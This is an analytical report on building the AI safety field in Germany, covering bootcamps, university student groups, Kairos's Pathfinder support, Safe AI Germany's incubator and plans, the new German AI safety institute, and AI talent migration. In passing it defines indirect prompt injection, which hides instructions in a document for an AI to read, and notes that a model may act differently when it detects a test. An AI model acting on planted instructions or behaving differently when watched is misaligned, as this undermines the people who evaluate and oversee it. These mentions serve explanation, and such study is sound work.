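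That is a demanding target for a programme that chooses people who already want to work in AI safety. Oliveira said ML4Good's founder had also tried hackathons, online courses and talks, and had found a bootcamp the most cost-effective way to get people to commit full time. Oliveira gave no figures. Participants agree to fill in surveys afterwards, but there was little other follow-up apart from occasional meetups.

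People in Germany don't need an ML4Good camp in their own country. *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* is by an Indian project manager who lives in Germany, had no background in machine learning and travelled to France to see whether the arguments about AI risk held up in discussion. By spring 2026, ML4Good was advertising its European technical camps by region, one for Western Europe and one for Central Europe. A separate German camp would save participants a train journey and might help them meet people they could see again at home.

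ML4Good could run a test that AI Safety Collab can't, by comparing the people it admits with applicants who only just missed out. If it interviews 40 people for 20 places, each camp leaves about 20 such applicants. It planned 12 camps in 2025, so a single year could provide about 240 people for the comparison.

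## Student groups at German universities

A student group can stay in touch with the same people for years, whereas AI Safety Collab lasts a few weeks and a bootcamp about ten days. This gives the group's organisers more chances to notice who is serious and help them with the next step. But the organisers are students too, and they are often about to graduate by the time they have learned to run a group well.

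### AI Safety Saarland

The best-documented group is AI Safety Saarland at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, founded by Manon Kempermann, who studied data science and AI. It opened in 2025 with a talk by Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI. People could attend at the campus innovation centre or on Zoom. At the event, the group also presented its plans for the semester, which included a research programme, a fellowship and more events. Student groups often use "fellowship" to mean a weekly reading course, so this one was probably not a paid research post.

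Kempermann organised a talk with Anthropic that had more than 300 attendees, according to SAIGE, where she later led the technical programme. This was very likely the kick-off, and the figure probably includes people on Zoom. Later events were smaller: 79 people attended a talk by Michael Hahn in February 2026 on how language models reason, and 78 had signed up for an evening of talks in April. That is still more than AI Safety Berlin usually attracts, in a city with about a twentieth of Berlin's population. Free pizza and a location within a few minutes' walk of most of the audience help attendance at the campus talks.

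AI Safety Saarland finds most of its speakers nearby. Saarbrücken has CISPA (a national research centre for information security), a site of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. For its *Semester Kickoff* on 16 April 2026, the group invited a researcher from CISPA, one from DFKI, and Christoph Endres, who co-discovered indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page for an AI system to read. Endres spoke again at the group's *AI Security Afternoon* in June, alongside three speakers from CISPA.

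Relying on local researchers saves money, but it also means the talks are about whatever those researchers study. In Saarbrücken, this is mostly security and privacy. AI Safety Saarland's *Guest Talk* (2026), for example, was about how image models memorise their training data and how to stop them from reproducing it. One of the June talks covered when simple models do better than complex ones on tables and graphs, which has little to do with severe harm from AI. A student could attend most of these events and hear very little about loss of control. However, AI companies want people with security skills, and the organisers included the difference between AI safety, security and ethics on the agenda for their April panel.

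Local speakers can also offer students work, though a famous speaker on Zoom may attract more people. The invitation to Hahn's talk, AI Safety Saarland's *Event* (2026), was aimed partly at people looking for a PhD position or a job as a "Hiwi", a paid student research assistant.

### The research incubator

AI Safety Saarland's most influential programme was its interdisciplinary research incubator, which SAIGE adapted for the whole country in 2026. The group doesn't seem to have published who could join the original, how it matched participants with mentors, how long the projects lasted or what they produced. SAIGE calls the model successful but doesn't say how many people took part or how many projects they finished.

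The national version suggests how the original may have worked. According to *Incubator (Spring 2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism website, participants began with a two-week introduction, which they could skip if they had already taken a similar course. They then spent about eight hours a week on a mentored project until July. That would be roughly 100 hours of research, four times as much as in BlueDot Impact's project sprint, while leaving students time to attend their lectures.

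A hackathon takes much less time. In November 2025 the Saarland group hosted a local site for a worldwide event run by BlueDot Impact and Apart Research, in which teams spent a weekend building defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. AI Safety Saarland's *AI Security Hackathon* (2025) advertised $10,000 in prizes, with places on the AGI Strategy course for the winners. The Saarland group had to provide a room, pizza and snacks, but not the judges or the prize money.

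### Aachen, Tübingen and the Hertie School

AI Safety Aachen is also student-led. It runs programmes, hackathons and discussions, and members help one another plan how to contribute through a career or advocacy. It has 47 members on the events site Meetup, though that is a poor guide to attendance. Its founder also helps run the city's large EA group, which was an obvious place to look for the AI safety group's first members.

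Much less is public about the student group in Tübingen, but the university teaches the subject. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) announces a weekly lecture with exercises for master's students, mainly on language models and AI agents, taught by the researchers Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping. Students earn six credit points, about a fifth of a normal semester's work, which gives them a good reason to finish. A volunteer reading group can't offer credit, and AI Safety Collab lost between a third and a half of its participants.

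Other universities use the term "AI safety" more broadly. RWTH Aachen's *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026* had places for 20 students, who worked in pairs on recent papers about subjects such as robustness, explainability, bias and privacy. A seminar in Saarbrücken, CISPA's *AI Safety*, included value alignment and the governance of powerful systems. A student could therefore complete a course on AI safety without discussing whether people might lose control of AI. A student group is still useful alongside such a course, and its organisers can invite the course's participants.

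The Hertie AI Policy Initiative in Berlin is for public policy students, who are more likely to work in a ministry or think tank than in a laboratory. AI Safety Berlin described the initiative, in the invitation to the two groups' joint discussion of *Europe 2031*, as a student-led platform for debate and research on AI governance that connects policy students with experts and "real opportunities in the field".

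The initiative may have an easier task than the technical groups, at least if its members want to work on German policy. Policy students don't need a powerful computer or a supervisor in machine learning, and German ministries and members of parliament are nearby. The initiative also presents itself as a forum for AI governance in general, which probably makes it more attractive to students who have no particular view about catastrophic risk, though some of them may never develop one.

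### One speaker on several campuses

In 2024 organisers found an inexpensive way for several groups to share a speaker. Kirchner, then at OpenAI, answered questions live for an audience online and at several German universities. Kirchner had recently co-written a paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, which tested whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. The evening began with a 25-minute introduction to AI safety, followed by 45 minutes with Kirchner and a short talk about what people could do. Each site then had time for drinks and conversation.

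At Ulm University, a group met in a campus café to watch the Q&A together. In *Live Q&A on AI and the Future of Humanity*, the organisers offered to collect anyone who couldn't find the room. Meeting in person was less convenient than watching at home, but it meant someone could tell newcomers about the next meeting. Few small groups could have persuaded an OpenAI researcher to visit, so a remote Q&A was a sensible use of one evening of Kirchner's time. There are no published attendance figures or reports of whether the audience came back.

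### Where groups have been active

Student groups can appear and disappear within a year, so any list of them goes out of date quickly. In Bonn, the mAI alignment lab, a university research group, started a reading group in February 2025. A group that seems to be the same one was still meeting over a year later, according to the Lamarr Institute's *AI Safety Reading Group* (2026). EA Bonn's *AI Safety Bonn Kick-Off* announced a separate fortnightly discussion group. AI Safety Würzburg introduces itself in almost the same words as the Aachen group, so one probably borrowed the other's text.

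| City | Group | Latest sign of activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin | Hertie AI Policy Initiative | *Europe 2031* discussion, second half of 2026 |
| Saarbrücken | AI Safety Saarland | Security talks, 19 June 2026 |
| Bonn | University reading group | Meeting on 12 May 2026 |
| Frankfurt and Nuremberg | New local groups | In preparation, March 2026 |
| Aachen | AI Safety Aachen | Weekend for organisers, early 2026 |
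| Tübingen | AI Safety Tübingen | SAIGE's director mentioned it in early 2026 |
| Ulm | Group at the university | Session with Kirchner, 2024 |
| Würzburg | AI Safety Würzburg | Undated listing with no events |

In early 2026, SAIGE's director, Jessica Pu Wang, listed the local groups she wanted to bring together but did not name Munich or Karlsruhe. This is surprising, since both cities have well-known technical universities and Munich has a large EA group. They may still have student groups that organise through private chats.

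The list is long partly because Germany's strong departments are spread over many cities, so each place needs its own volunteers, room and speakers. Tzu Kit Chan, who previously ran Stanford's AI safety group and now advises SAIGE, compared Germany with Australia and New Zealand, where interested people also live far apart. Chan concluded that much of the work should happen online. The Saarland talks suggest that some of it should happen in person, because a student is more likely to get a research job from someone nearby.

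### Semesters and theses

Most international programmes follow a different calendar from German universities. Lectures in Tübingen ran from 13 April to 20 July in 2026, and the winter semester at German universities usually lasts from mid-October to early or mid-February. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub, for example, scheduled the in-person week of its research programme MARS for mid-July, and the winners of the November hackathon were to spend the first week of December in London.

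Some programmes fit the German academic calendar much better. Pivotal Research (2025) advertised a nine-week London fellowship from 9 February to 10 April 2026, with a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000. It ended on a Friday, and lectures in Tübingen began the following Monday. Many students have exams during the break, but a determined applicant could probably work around them. Most public universities charge no tuition, so an extra semester costs little beyond living expenses. The calendar is an annoyance for someone who has won a fellowship, but a bigger problem for short events and introductory courses, because few people will rearrange a degree to attend one.

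Local groups have to work around the same dates. AI Safety Saarland held public talks on 30 January, 6 February, 16 April and 19 June 2026. The gap of nearly ten weeks over the spring break was long enough for people who became interested in February to lose interest.

German master's degrees also help field-building because they usually end with a thesis of about six months, supervised by an academic. AI safety has too few people to supervise newcomers, and universities already pay for thesis supervision. A student who would have written about film recommendation can instead write about detecting deception in language models, without moving or giving up income.

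Kempermann, for example, organised events while writing a thesis at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems on red-teaming AI agents (deliberately trying to make them misbehave to find their weaknesses). She also worked as a research assistant and, according to SAIGE, presented a paper at a 2026 conference in Paris on how hard it is to evaluate whether language models are safe for their users. When she applies for a job, she will have supervisors who can describe her work.

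Writing a thesis on AI safety depends on finding a willing supervisor. The personal web page of Marlon May, who researches the safety of AI agents at TU Darmstadt and DFKI, has a note for students about thesis topics. Other students may have to persuade a professor whose main interest is something else. AI Grid, a German programme for young AI researchers, accepts master's students who are writing a thesis on AI, but it covers AI in general rather than safety. A student group can help most by reaching students before they choose a topic and telling them which nearby researchers would be open to supervising a thesis on safety.

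### Leaders who graduate

A master's degree normally takes two years. A student who discovers the group in the first semester might be ready to lead it in the third, but has to write a thesis in the fourth. The next leader therefore has to be ready within about a year, and a group that starts looking in the spring may have nobody by October.

SAIGE describes Germany's existing groups as "volatile student initiatives", which is harsh but probably fair. But losing a leader can be good for the wider field. A former key organiser of EA Aachen now directs EA Switzerland, and Kempermann joined SAIGE as its technical lead. The Saarland group was still holding events five months later, though it is unclear how much of the work others had taken over.

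The reading group in Bonn may last longer because a research lab started it. Its organisers have a professional reason to read the papers, and the lab will probably outlast any one student. The meeting in May 2026 lasted an hour and covered a single paper, a format that is easy to keep going. But a lab has less reason to work on recruitment or career advice, so this model suits students who already know they want to do research.

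### Kairos and the Pathfinder programme

The main international supporter of these groups is Kairos, an American nonprofit founded in 2024 to bring more people into AI safety. Its Pathfinder programme supports student organisers worldwide. Kairos took over this work in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, which had been funding organisers directly.

At the time, Kairos offered each group $500 to start and more once the organisers had drawn up a budget. Some graduate students could also receive a stipend. Groups without a legal entity get a payment card with a spending limit, so nobody has to receive the group's money in a personal bank account or explain it to the tax office. The card may be more useful than the $500 to German students who would otherwise have to register an association to pay for small expenses such as food.

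Each organiser also has regular calls with an experienced mentor, who has typically run a university group for at least a year. This partly makes up for turnover, because a new leader can learn from the mentor even if their predecessor has left. Kempermann has been one of the mentors. The founder of AI Safety Aachen received a separate Pathfinder grant, for organisers who need money but no mentoring.

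Pathfinder's calendar is less convenient for German students. Kairos asked mentors to apply by 28 July and promised decisions by 3 August (*Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder (Fall '26)!*, 2026). If the programme follows the American semester, it begins during the German summer break and ends around Christmas, when German students still have about a third of their lectures left. The grants without mentoring are available all year.

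Kairos (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years. Pathfinder had already grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, though Kairos has not published how many are in Germany. Kairos now plans to pay regional organisers who would each support several groups. This would suit Germany well, since a paid organiser could keep groups in five or six cities running as their student leaders changed. Nico Hillbrand, who organises in Aachen, welcomed SAIGE because it promised support beyond what Kairos and the EA network already provided.

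### From a reading group to a career

Jonathan Mannhart, who also runs a local group, thinks attending a reading group often doesn't lead to meeting people who could help someone change career. Mannhart said this in support of SAIGE's request for funding, which was a reason to stress what local groups lack, but the criticism also applies to the kind of group Mannhart runs. Employers want to hear from someone who has worked with an applicant, but after ten weeks of discussing papers, the other members can confirm only that the applicant attended and read carefully.

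The German groups have tried to give members something more useful to show. Members who join an incubator or write a thesis have a supervisor who can recommend them, and those who take part in a hackathon at least leave with a prototype. Aachen's members help one another with career plans. In early 2026, organisers from Aachen and Saarland spent a weekend with Wang working out what local groups needed most. None of the groups has published how many members went on to a fellowship or a job.

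Kairos offers two possible next steps. SPAR, its research programme, pairs participants with mentors. In its latest round, it expected to accept well over 500 people from 6,000 applications, or around one in ten, while many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent. Kairos also runs workshops for about 30 people at a time, which it considers the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety working on it full time. It has not published the data behind this judgement, but ML4Good's founder reached a similar conclusion about bootcamps.

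Kairos found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. It used an AI agent to search for them, checked each case by hand and counted only organisations that met a fairly high standard. Many of the 80 had previously had contact with the field only through Kairos, which makes it more likely that the programmes made a difference. But the total covers all of Kairos's programmes, including Pathfinder, whose participants are group organisers. Members of their groups would be counted only if they had also taken part in a Kairos programme.

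In Germany too, the successful careers that are easiest to trace belong to people who ran a group. They had to write to researchers, raise money and persuade strangers to come, and they met people who could later recommend them. A group could give more members this experience by letting each of them invite a speaker or run an event. This would also prepare more people to take over when the group's leader graduates.

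## Safe AI Germany, a national organisation begun in 2026

Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) aims to offer nationwide what the stronger student groups offer in their own cities. Jessica Pu Wang, a mathematician, started it in January 2026 with her own money and a team of volunteers. By autumn a second person had joined her full time, and SAIGE had run a research incubator and was planning a residential fellowship in Berlin. It has not published results from the incubator, so the case for it still depends mainly on its explanation of why so few people from Germany work in AI safety.

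### Earlier attempts at coordination

German organisers had discussed a central organisation many times, according to Evander Hammer, who had worked on ML4Good's bootcamps and AI Safety Collab. Before Germany had one, researchers and field-builders from several countries founded the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) in spring 2023 because Europe's groups had little contact. ENAIS planned to build a directory of members, support events and help independent researchers with practical matters such as finding a legal employer. It had no funding, and its board of temporary volunteers advised anyone hoping for a permanent post not to quit their job yet.

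By late 2024 ENAIS was holding a monthly call for people who ran AI safety groups. ENAIS's *There are now monthly coordination calls for European AIS field builders* lists each call as running from 17:45 to 18:10, a total of five hours a year. That is enough time to learn what other groups are planning, but not to run a programme.

ENAIS also tried to start a group in Brussels, where several think tanks worked on AI safety but no established group had paid staff. In *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, Gergő asked for founders, volunteers and donors. Germany has too many university cities for a small European network to start a group in each one.

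A national organisation could also take on jobs that were too big for a local group. Martin Milbradt, a community builder in Berlin, thought a German AI safety day would be hard to hold without an organisation behind it, and wanted more material in German. Wang hoped to register an association and provide shared software, so that local organisers would have less administration. EA Germany already had staff and a legal structure, but had decided in 2024 not to run AI safety programmes.

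### Volunteers and one large gift

Wang had worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, where she recruited people for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. She decided to start SAIGE in December 2025. Manon Kempermann, the founder of AI Safety Saarland, agreed to lead the technical programme without pay at first, and other volunteers took on governance, communications and translation. SAIGE acknowledged that its core team was relatively new to AI safety, so it recruited more experienced advisers to review its plans.

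Wang asked for money on Manifund, a website where people propose projects and donors choose which to support. The appeal originally had to raise at least $50,000, but Manifund lowered this minimum to $5,000 at her request. Her Manifund account lists 20 gifts to SAIGE by about September 2026, totalling $89,321, without naming the donors. The largest gift, $80,000, was made around the time of the public launch in March. Two others were for $5,000 and $3,000, and the remaining 17 totalled $1,321.

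The Foresight Institute also awarded Wang a fellowship for her work on SAIGE, but has not published the amount. For the first six months, Wang was the only person working full time. Johannes Koch then joined her, probably around July. In 2024, EA Germany spent about €130,000 on its core activities per full-time employee. At that rate, the Manifund donations would fund SAIGE for well under a year with even one employee.

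More than 25 people praised the project on SAIGE's funding page, but many were connected to it. Tzu Kit Chan is its executive adviser, Joschka Braun had volunteered as a speaker and mentor, Pip Foweraker had helped with the budget, and several others knew Wang personally. Their comments are decent evidence that people in the field trust Wang, which matters for an organisation that depends on volunteers. But most wrote before the incubator began, so they could not have known whether it would work.

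Hammer's comment is more informative because he had seen earlier attempts. He called SAIGE the best-prepared attempt so far and "definitely worth a try", but with no guarantee of success.

### Why so few people enter the field

SAIGE argues that Germany has many capable technical graduates but that almost none of them go into AI safety, because they lack the context and infrastructure. It says a national programme could bring some of them into the field.

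The claim about graduates is well supported. Besides the 35 per cent of master's degrees that are in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, SAIGE cites about 300,000 students a year in these subjects and more than 110,000 in law, some of whom could work in governance. The pool is large, but it includes civil engineers as well as machine learning graduates, and the figures don't measure how many people have the skills that AI safety needs.

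SAIGE gives no figure for its claim that "virtually none" of these people enter the field. The claim is probably right, but the same would be true of any large country. Even if the field had 3,000 people and all of them had studied in Germany, they would equal only 1 per cent of the 300,000 students SAIGE counts in a single year.

It would be more useful to know whether people from Germany are rarer in AI safety, relative to population, than people from, say, France or the Netherlands. MATS could help by counting how many of its 631 alumni studied in each country. Someone could also use LinkedIn to make a rough count in a few days.

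SAIGE's argument is weakest on why technical graduates choose ordinary industry. It writes that they do so "simply because" they lack context and infrastructure, but it offers no evidence for this, and there are other plausible reasons. Mechanical engineering alone employs 1.3 million people in Germany and can offer a graduate a secure job close to home. Robert Kralisch, who organises the research programme AI Safety Camp and supports SAIGE, thinks German culture discourages people from taking risks with their careers. Some graduates have presumably heard the arguments about AI risk and disagree with them.

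Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, who applied to be a mentor, pointed out that some people leave Germany for AI safety work, while many others take a different job where they live or never learn that such a career exists. A talk or an introductory course may help people who have never heard of the field, but it does little for those who know it well and can't find paid work in it.

SAIGE could learn more by asking the people who sign up for its programmes what has kept them out of the field so far. The answers would be somewhat biased, since engineers with no interest in AI safety would not sign up, but they would still show whether interested people mostly lack information, money or a suitable job.

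SAIGE also needs a strict measure of success to find out whether a national programme can redirect people's careers. Its present definition includes permanent jobs, contracts and fellowships such as MATS, but also founding an initiative or unpaid work such as advising policymakers or giving educational talks. An engineer who stayed at a car company and gave one talk might therefore count as a success. The talk could well be worthwhile, but SAIGE should report it separately from a new career. Chan acknowledged that the team was "operating on best guesses" and would have to experiment to find out what worked in Germany.

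SAIGE also makes the political argument that Germany cast the deciding vote for the EU's AI Act when other large member states were resisting it. If Germany has that much influence, a few well-informed people in its ministries might matter more than a larger number of new researchers. This is a good argument for SAIGE's governance work, but it has little to do with engineering degrees.

### The incubator

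SAIGE adapted the Saarland group's incubator so that people could take part online from anywhere in Germany. It scheduled the first round for April to July 2026, to fit the German semester. Kempermann led the technical track, and a lawyer with more than 15 years' experience helping governments with new policies led the governance track. According to *Incubator (Spring 2026)*, participants would present their work at key points and could extend their projects afterwards. SAIGE also arranged fortnightly talks for them, open to others if there was room.

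SAIGE received 69 applications from people who wanted to mentor a project, a surprising number for a field short of supervisors. With its advisers' help, it accepted 22 (32 per cent). It said it did not have the capacity for more, so SAIGE's ability to run projects, rather than a lack of supervisors, limited this round.

This doesn't mean the wider shortage of mentors is exaggerated. An online programme can recruit mentors from any country, and guiding a part-time project takes much less time than supervising a new employee. Some applicants were probably also early in their own careers. They could help a beginner finish a project, but their recommendation would impress an employer less than one from a senior researcher.

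| Activity in 2026 | Published figure | Figures still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online launch, 4 March | Nearly 300 registrations | Attendance |
| Incubator, April to July | 69 mentor applications, 22 accepted | Participants, completions, jobs |
| Track for professionals | 43 applications by late February | People accepted, career changes |
| First in-person talk, 28 April | 85 people listed as attending | People who later joined a programme |

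If two to four people worked on each project, the incubator would have had between 44 and 88 participants. SAIGE hasn't published how many took part or how many of them finished, and nobody has reported a job that resulted from the incubator. A few months after the first round is too soon to expect many jobs, but SAIGE could already publish the projects, the number finished, and the number of participants who had applied for a fellowship.

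### Professionals and new local groups

The Pivot Track is for mid-career professionals. SAIGE runs it with High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people find work with more social benefit, and Impact Academy, which runs training programmes. Successif, another careers organisation, agreed to hold a workshop on 11 March. The track received 43 applications within a few weeks of opening, when SAIGE was barely two months old. AI safety is short of experienced people, so one successful applicant who can manage a team might be worth several graduates. SAIGE has not reported how many of the 43 applicants received help or changed jobs.

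SAIGE also offers basic support to people starting local groups. In February Wang named Frankfurt, Bonn and Kassel as the next cities. By the launch announcement in March, Nuremberg had replaced Kassel. Such plans depend on one or two volunteers and can change quickly. Wang thought Frankfurt was a particularly good place to reach professionals.

The Frankfurt AI Safety Meetup planned to hold its first session in a café in the east of the city. The two-hour programme required no prior knowledge and included a 20-minute introduction to AI safety, half an hour of discussion and plenty of time to get to know people. Almost anyone who knows something about the subject could organise such an evening, so SAIGE's help will probably matter more later, when the group needs speakers or a new leader. SAIGE wanted to hold a retreat for local leaders every six months if it could get funding.

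### Events for a wider audience

SAIGE's public events began online. SAIGE and BlueDot Impact planned an hour on Zoom for BlueDot's *Launch*, half of it for three rounds of conversation in small groups. Someone in a town with no AI safety group could meet several other interested people without travelling.

Tilman Räuker gave the first in-person talk at the Foresight node in Berlin. Räuker co-directs Pivotal Research, which runs the London fellowship, and advises and mentors at SAIGE. According to Safe AI Germany's *Talent Needs in AI Safety*, the talk was to cover what different employers look for and how people can move into the field. This information is useful to beginners and hard to get from a reading group made up only of beginners.

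Later events focused more on policy. For *An AI Safety and Prosperity Institute for Germany?*, SAIGE and the Hertie AI Policy Initiative invited Lucy Czachowski, head of AI and cloud policy at Bitkom, and Jacob Schaal, who studies the effects of AI on work. They were to discuss whether Germany's planned AI safety institute should also address AI's economic effects. The event was fully booked, but its subject would also have attracted people mainly interested in the economy.

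Wang then planned a Europe-wide event with the Foresight Institute. Safe AI Germany's *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day* describes talks, workshops and a closing panel on government AI security institutes, with about 230 guests expected. BlueDot Impact and the Global Technology Risk Foundation supported the event, which also received $30,000 through Manifund.

The programme also included a showcase of incubator projects. This could help participants more than another talk would, because employers and possible mentors could see their work and ask about it. Wang also hoped the day would build trust between researchers and policymakers.

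### A residential fellowship in Berlin

Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang* says SAIGE plans to set up a residential fellowship in Berlin. This would fill the largest gap in the German route into AI safety, since most people now have to go abroad for one. SAIGE has not announced a date, number of places or budget.

A fellowship would cost far more than the incubator, whose participants live at home and support themselves. MATS (2026) offered its autumn fellows $5,000 a month for about ten weeks, plus housing, meals and $8,000 a month for computing. Stipends alone for ten fellows would come to about $115,000, more than the $89,321 SAIGE had raised on Manifund for its general work. At the lower end of Pivotal Research's rate, ten fellows would still cost £60,000, though the Foresight node might be able to provide desks.

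Recruiting mentors could be harder than raising money. Many of the mentors whom employers trust most are in London and the Bay Area, and mentoring by weekly video call would lose much of the advantage of a residential programme. SAIGE could start with a small group and a few mentors willing to spend several weeks in Berlin. Räuker's experience at Pivotal Research should help, but a new fellowship would take time to earn a reputation.

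### The risks SAIGE foresaw

Wang warned that SAIGE relied heavily on her own work and could lose momentum if she burned out or became ill. Her remedy was to hire a technical lead, a governance lead, a communications manager and an operations specialist.

Koch's arrival has reduced the risk somewhat, but SAIGE does not appear to have filled all four posts with paid staff. Wang was also responsible for fundraising, outreach and the website, and was the main organiser of the European event, though she was hiring someone to help with its operations.

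Many donors and mentors support SAIGE because they trust Wang personally, so more staff would solve only part of the problem. Registering SAIGE as an association would help, since its members could then elect a board with the authority to appoint a new director. SAIGE had postponed registration until it had more money.

Wang also worried that participants might finish the incubator without being good enough for MATS or a major AI safety organisation, and return to ordinary technology jobs. She wrote that the counterfactual impact would then be "near zero". If 60 participants applied to a fellowship that accepts 3 per cent of applicants, and did no better than average, only about two would get in.

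SAIGE responds by selecting people more strictly, testing their technical ability and interviewing them about their values. This would almost certainly raise the conversion rate but might not raise the counterfactual effect, because the strongest applicants are also the most likely to reach MATS without SAIGE. The incubator can make the biggest difference to people who are nearly good enough and would improve with 100 hours of supervised research.

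SAIGE wants to redirect engineers who have never thought much about catastrophic risk, but they may do badly in an interview about whether they share its concerns. SAIGE would do better to ask whether they are willing to take the arguments seriously, and leave questions about commitment until they have finished the introductory course.

### What "Sicherheit" means

German has one everyday word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security. Wang feared that engineers would associate "AI safety" with industrial standards, cybersecurity or data protection, and dismiss it as boring compliance work.

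This is a reasonable fear. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a three-year project to develop a uniform way of proving that AI in automated vehicles is safe, which should help manufacturers get regulatory approval. The project has 24 partners and a budget of €34.5 million, several hundred times what SAIGE raised on Manifund. An engineer who came across the name "Safe AI Germany" could easily assume that it did the same sort of work.

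SAIGE responds by starting with ideas that German engineers already respect, such as reliability engineering and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Wang says this appeals to the "TÜV mindset", named after the companies that inspect cars and industrial equipment in Germany. Once engineers are interested, SAIGE can introduce them to the risks from advanced AI.

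The approach has a good chance of getting their attention, and AI safety would benefit from their habit of asking how a system could fail and demanding evidence before anyone relies on it. But inspection is only a partial analogy for AI safety work. An inspector can test a brake against a precise specification, and the brake works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Nobody has a complete specification for how an advanced AI system should behave, and a model may act differently when it detects a test. SAIGE would have to explain this early, or it might recruit people who expect ordinary product testing.

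The German government has since made the subject more familiar. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Security Council formally decided to create the institute on 8 June 2026. German newspapers call it the *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, in which *Sicherheit* covers both the "safety" and the "security" of the English name.

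The institute began work in Berlin at the end of August. heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026) gives its motto as "KI muss kontrollierbar bleiben" ("AI must remain controllable"), which is close to SAIGE's concern. But Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) still describes the institute's subject in older terms, as how reliably AI systems work and how to protect them from attack and misuse.

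SAIGE could use this publicity for more outreach in German. It had 12 volunteer translators by February, but Wang said it would need operations staff to make full use of them for something like a national AI safety day or a careers fair. Its funding appeal and its announcements for the launch, the Berlin talk and the Hertie event were all in English. That suits researchers, who mostly work in English, but it suits local politicians and engineers who have spent twenty years at a German company less well. For them, the phrase "keeping AI controllable", put into German, may explain the subject more clearly than any translation of "AI safety".

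## Why people leave for London or the Bay Area, work remotely or stay

Some of the people SAIGE and the local groups reach will leave Germany to work on AI safety. Others will work from Germany for an employer abroad, and many will take a job in another field. Nobody has counted how many do each. The available studies follow AI researchers and engineers in general, most of whom do work unrelated to safety.

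### Where AI researchers go

Maham, Heumann and colleagues (2023) carried out the most detailed German study, *AI Talent Flows in Germany*, for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank now called interface. It follows the careers of doctoral students and describes the situation in 2022. The team started with 111 researchers in Germany who had each published at least 12 papers at major AI conferences since 2012, then used current and archived web pages to find the names of 1,557 people who were doing or had done a doctorate under one of them. They found LinkedIn profiles for 58 per cent of these people. Of those with profiles, 396 had finished their doctorates, on average three years earlier, and listed a current employer.

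| Country of work | Graduates | Share | Common employers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 249 | 63% | Amazon, Bosch, Siemens |
| United States | 52 | 13% | Meta, Amazon, Apple |
| Switzerland | 27 | 7% | Google, ETH Zurich, Meta |
| Other EU countries | 25 | 6% | Mostly research institutions |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 5% | Meta, DeepMind, University of Oxford |
| Elsewhere | 22 | 6% | |

More than half of the doctoral students had taken their first degree outside Germany. They were more likely to leave afterwards than those with a German first degree (46 per cent compared with 31 per cent). Maham and colleagues did not ask anyone why they had moved and warn that their data cannot explain it. People without a LinkedIn profile may have made different choices.

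The think tank's recent work is more encouraging for Germany. In *Talent in, Talent out*, Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni (2026) used professional profiles from September 2025 to count more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers in the country. Only three countries had more, not counting China, where the data were too poor. They also found that, for the first time in years, more AI professionals were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way.

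Some of the growth figures are hard to believe. According to Science Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* (2026), the number of AI researchers and engineers rose by 65 per cent in Germany in a year and fell by 45 per cent in France. France can hardly have lost nearly half of its AI researchers and engineers to other countries in twelve months. Changes in how people described their jobs, or in how the data company collected and sorted the profiles, probably explain part of the fall and could explain part of Germany's rise.

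Other sources still describe a drain. Euronews (2026), drawing partly on a 2024 interface report, reported that Germany sends large numbers of AI professionals abroad, mainly to the United States and Britain, and that Europe as a whole loses senior people. This is compatible with the OECD's finding that Germany has a net gain in AI skills from migration, since arrivals can outnumber departures. An engineer who moves to Germany offsets one who leaves in the national total, but does not replace the organiser a local group has lost.

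Berlin's groups may have more of this turnover than others, if people who studied abroad are still more likely to leave. Pal and Schneider (2026) estimate in *Germany's AI Divide* that 38 per cent of Berlin's AI workforce studied abroad, compared with under a quarter in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Aachen and Bonn.

### A field too small to appear in the data

Most AI safety workers in Germany could leave without visibly changing these statistics. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers worldwide, 600 of them in technical research. The entire field would be less than 1 per cent of the roughly 117,000 AI professionals that Pal and Schneider count in Germany alone, using a broader definition that includes software and data specialists.

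Migration studies also measure success differently, by whether researchers stay in the country. By that measure, Germany loses a doctoral student in Tübingen who joins a safety team at Google DeepMind in London and keeps a classmate who stays to improve Amazon's product recommendations, even though only the first becomes an AI safety researcher.

Fellowships could supply better figures, since most of their participants already want to work in AI safety. Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay estimates that about 80 per cent still work in the field, but does not report where they live or came from. Clay calls the estimate preliminary because it relied on AI tools and quick personal judgements. It may also be too high, since some of the people were still on a fellowship.

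MATS's 2025 alumni survey received 123 responses and grouped respondents' employers by type, such as nonprofit or AI company, but not by country. Clay's dataset, which is available on request, might already show how many fellows studied in Germany and how many of those now live there.

### London and the Bay Area

The best available evidence on where the jobs are is an old count in a forum discussion, *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*. A job seeker started the discussion because most suitable jobs required a move they were "not very eager" to make. Someone replied with a count of the AI safety and policy jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board. Of the 112 jobs, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London and 35 were elsewhere or remote, so nearly seven in ten were in San Francisco or London. The count is undated and covers only one board, and the exact shares will have changed since.

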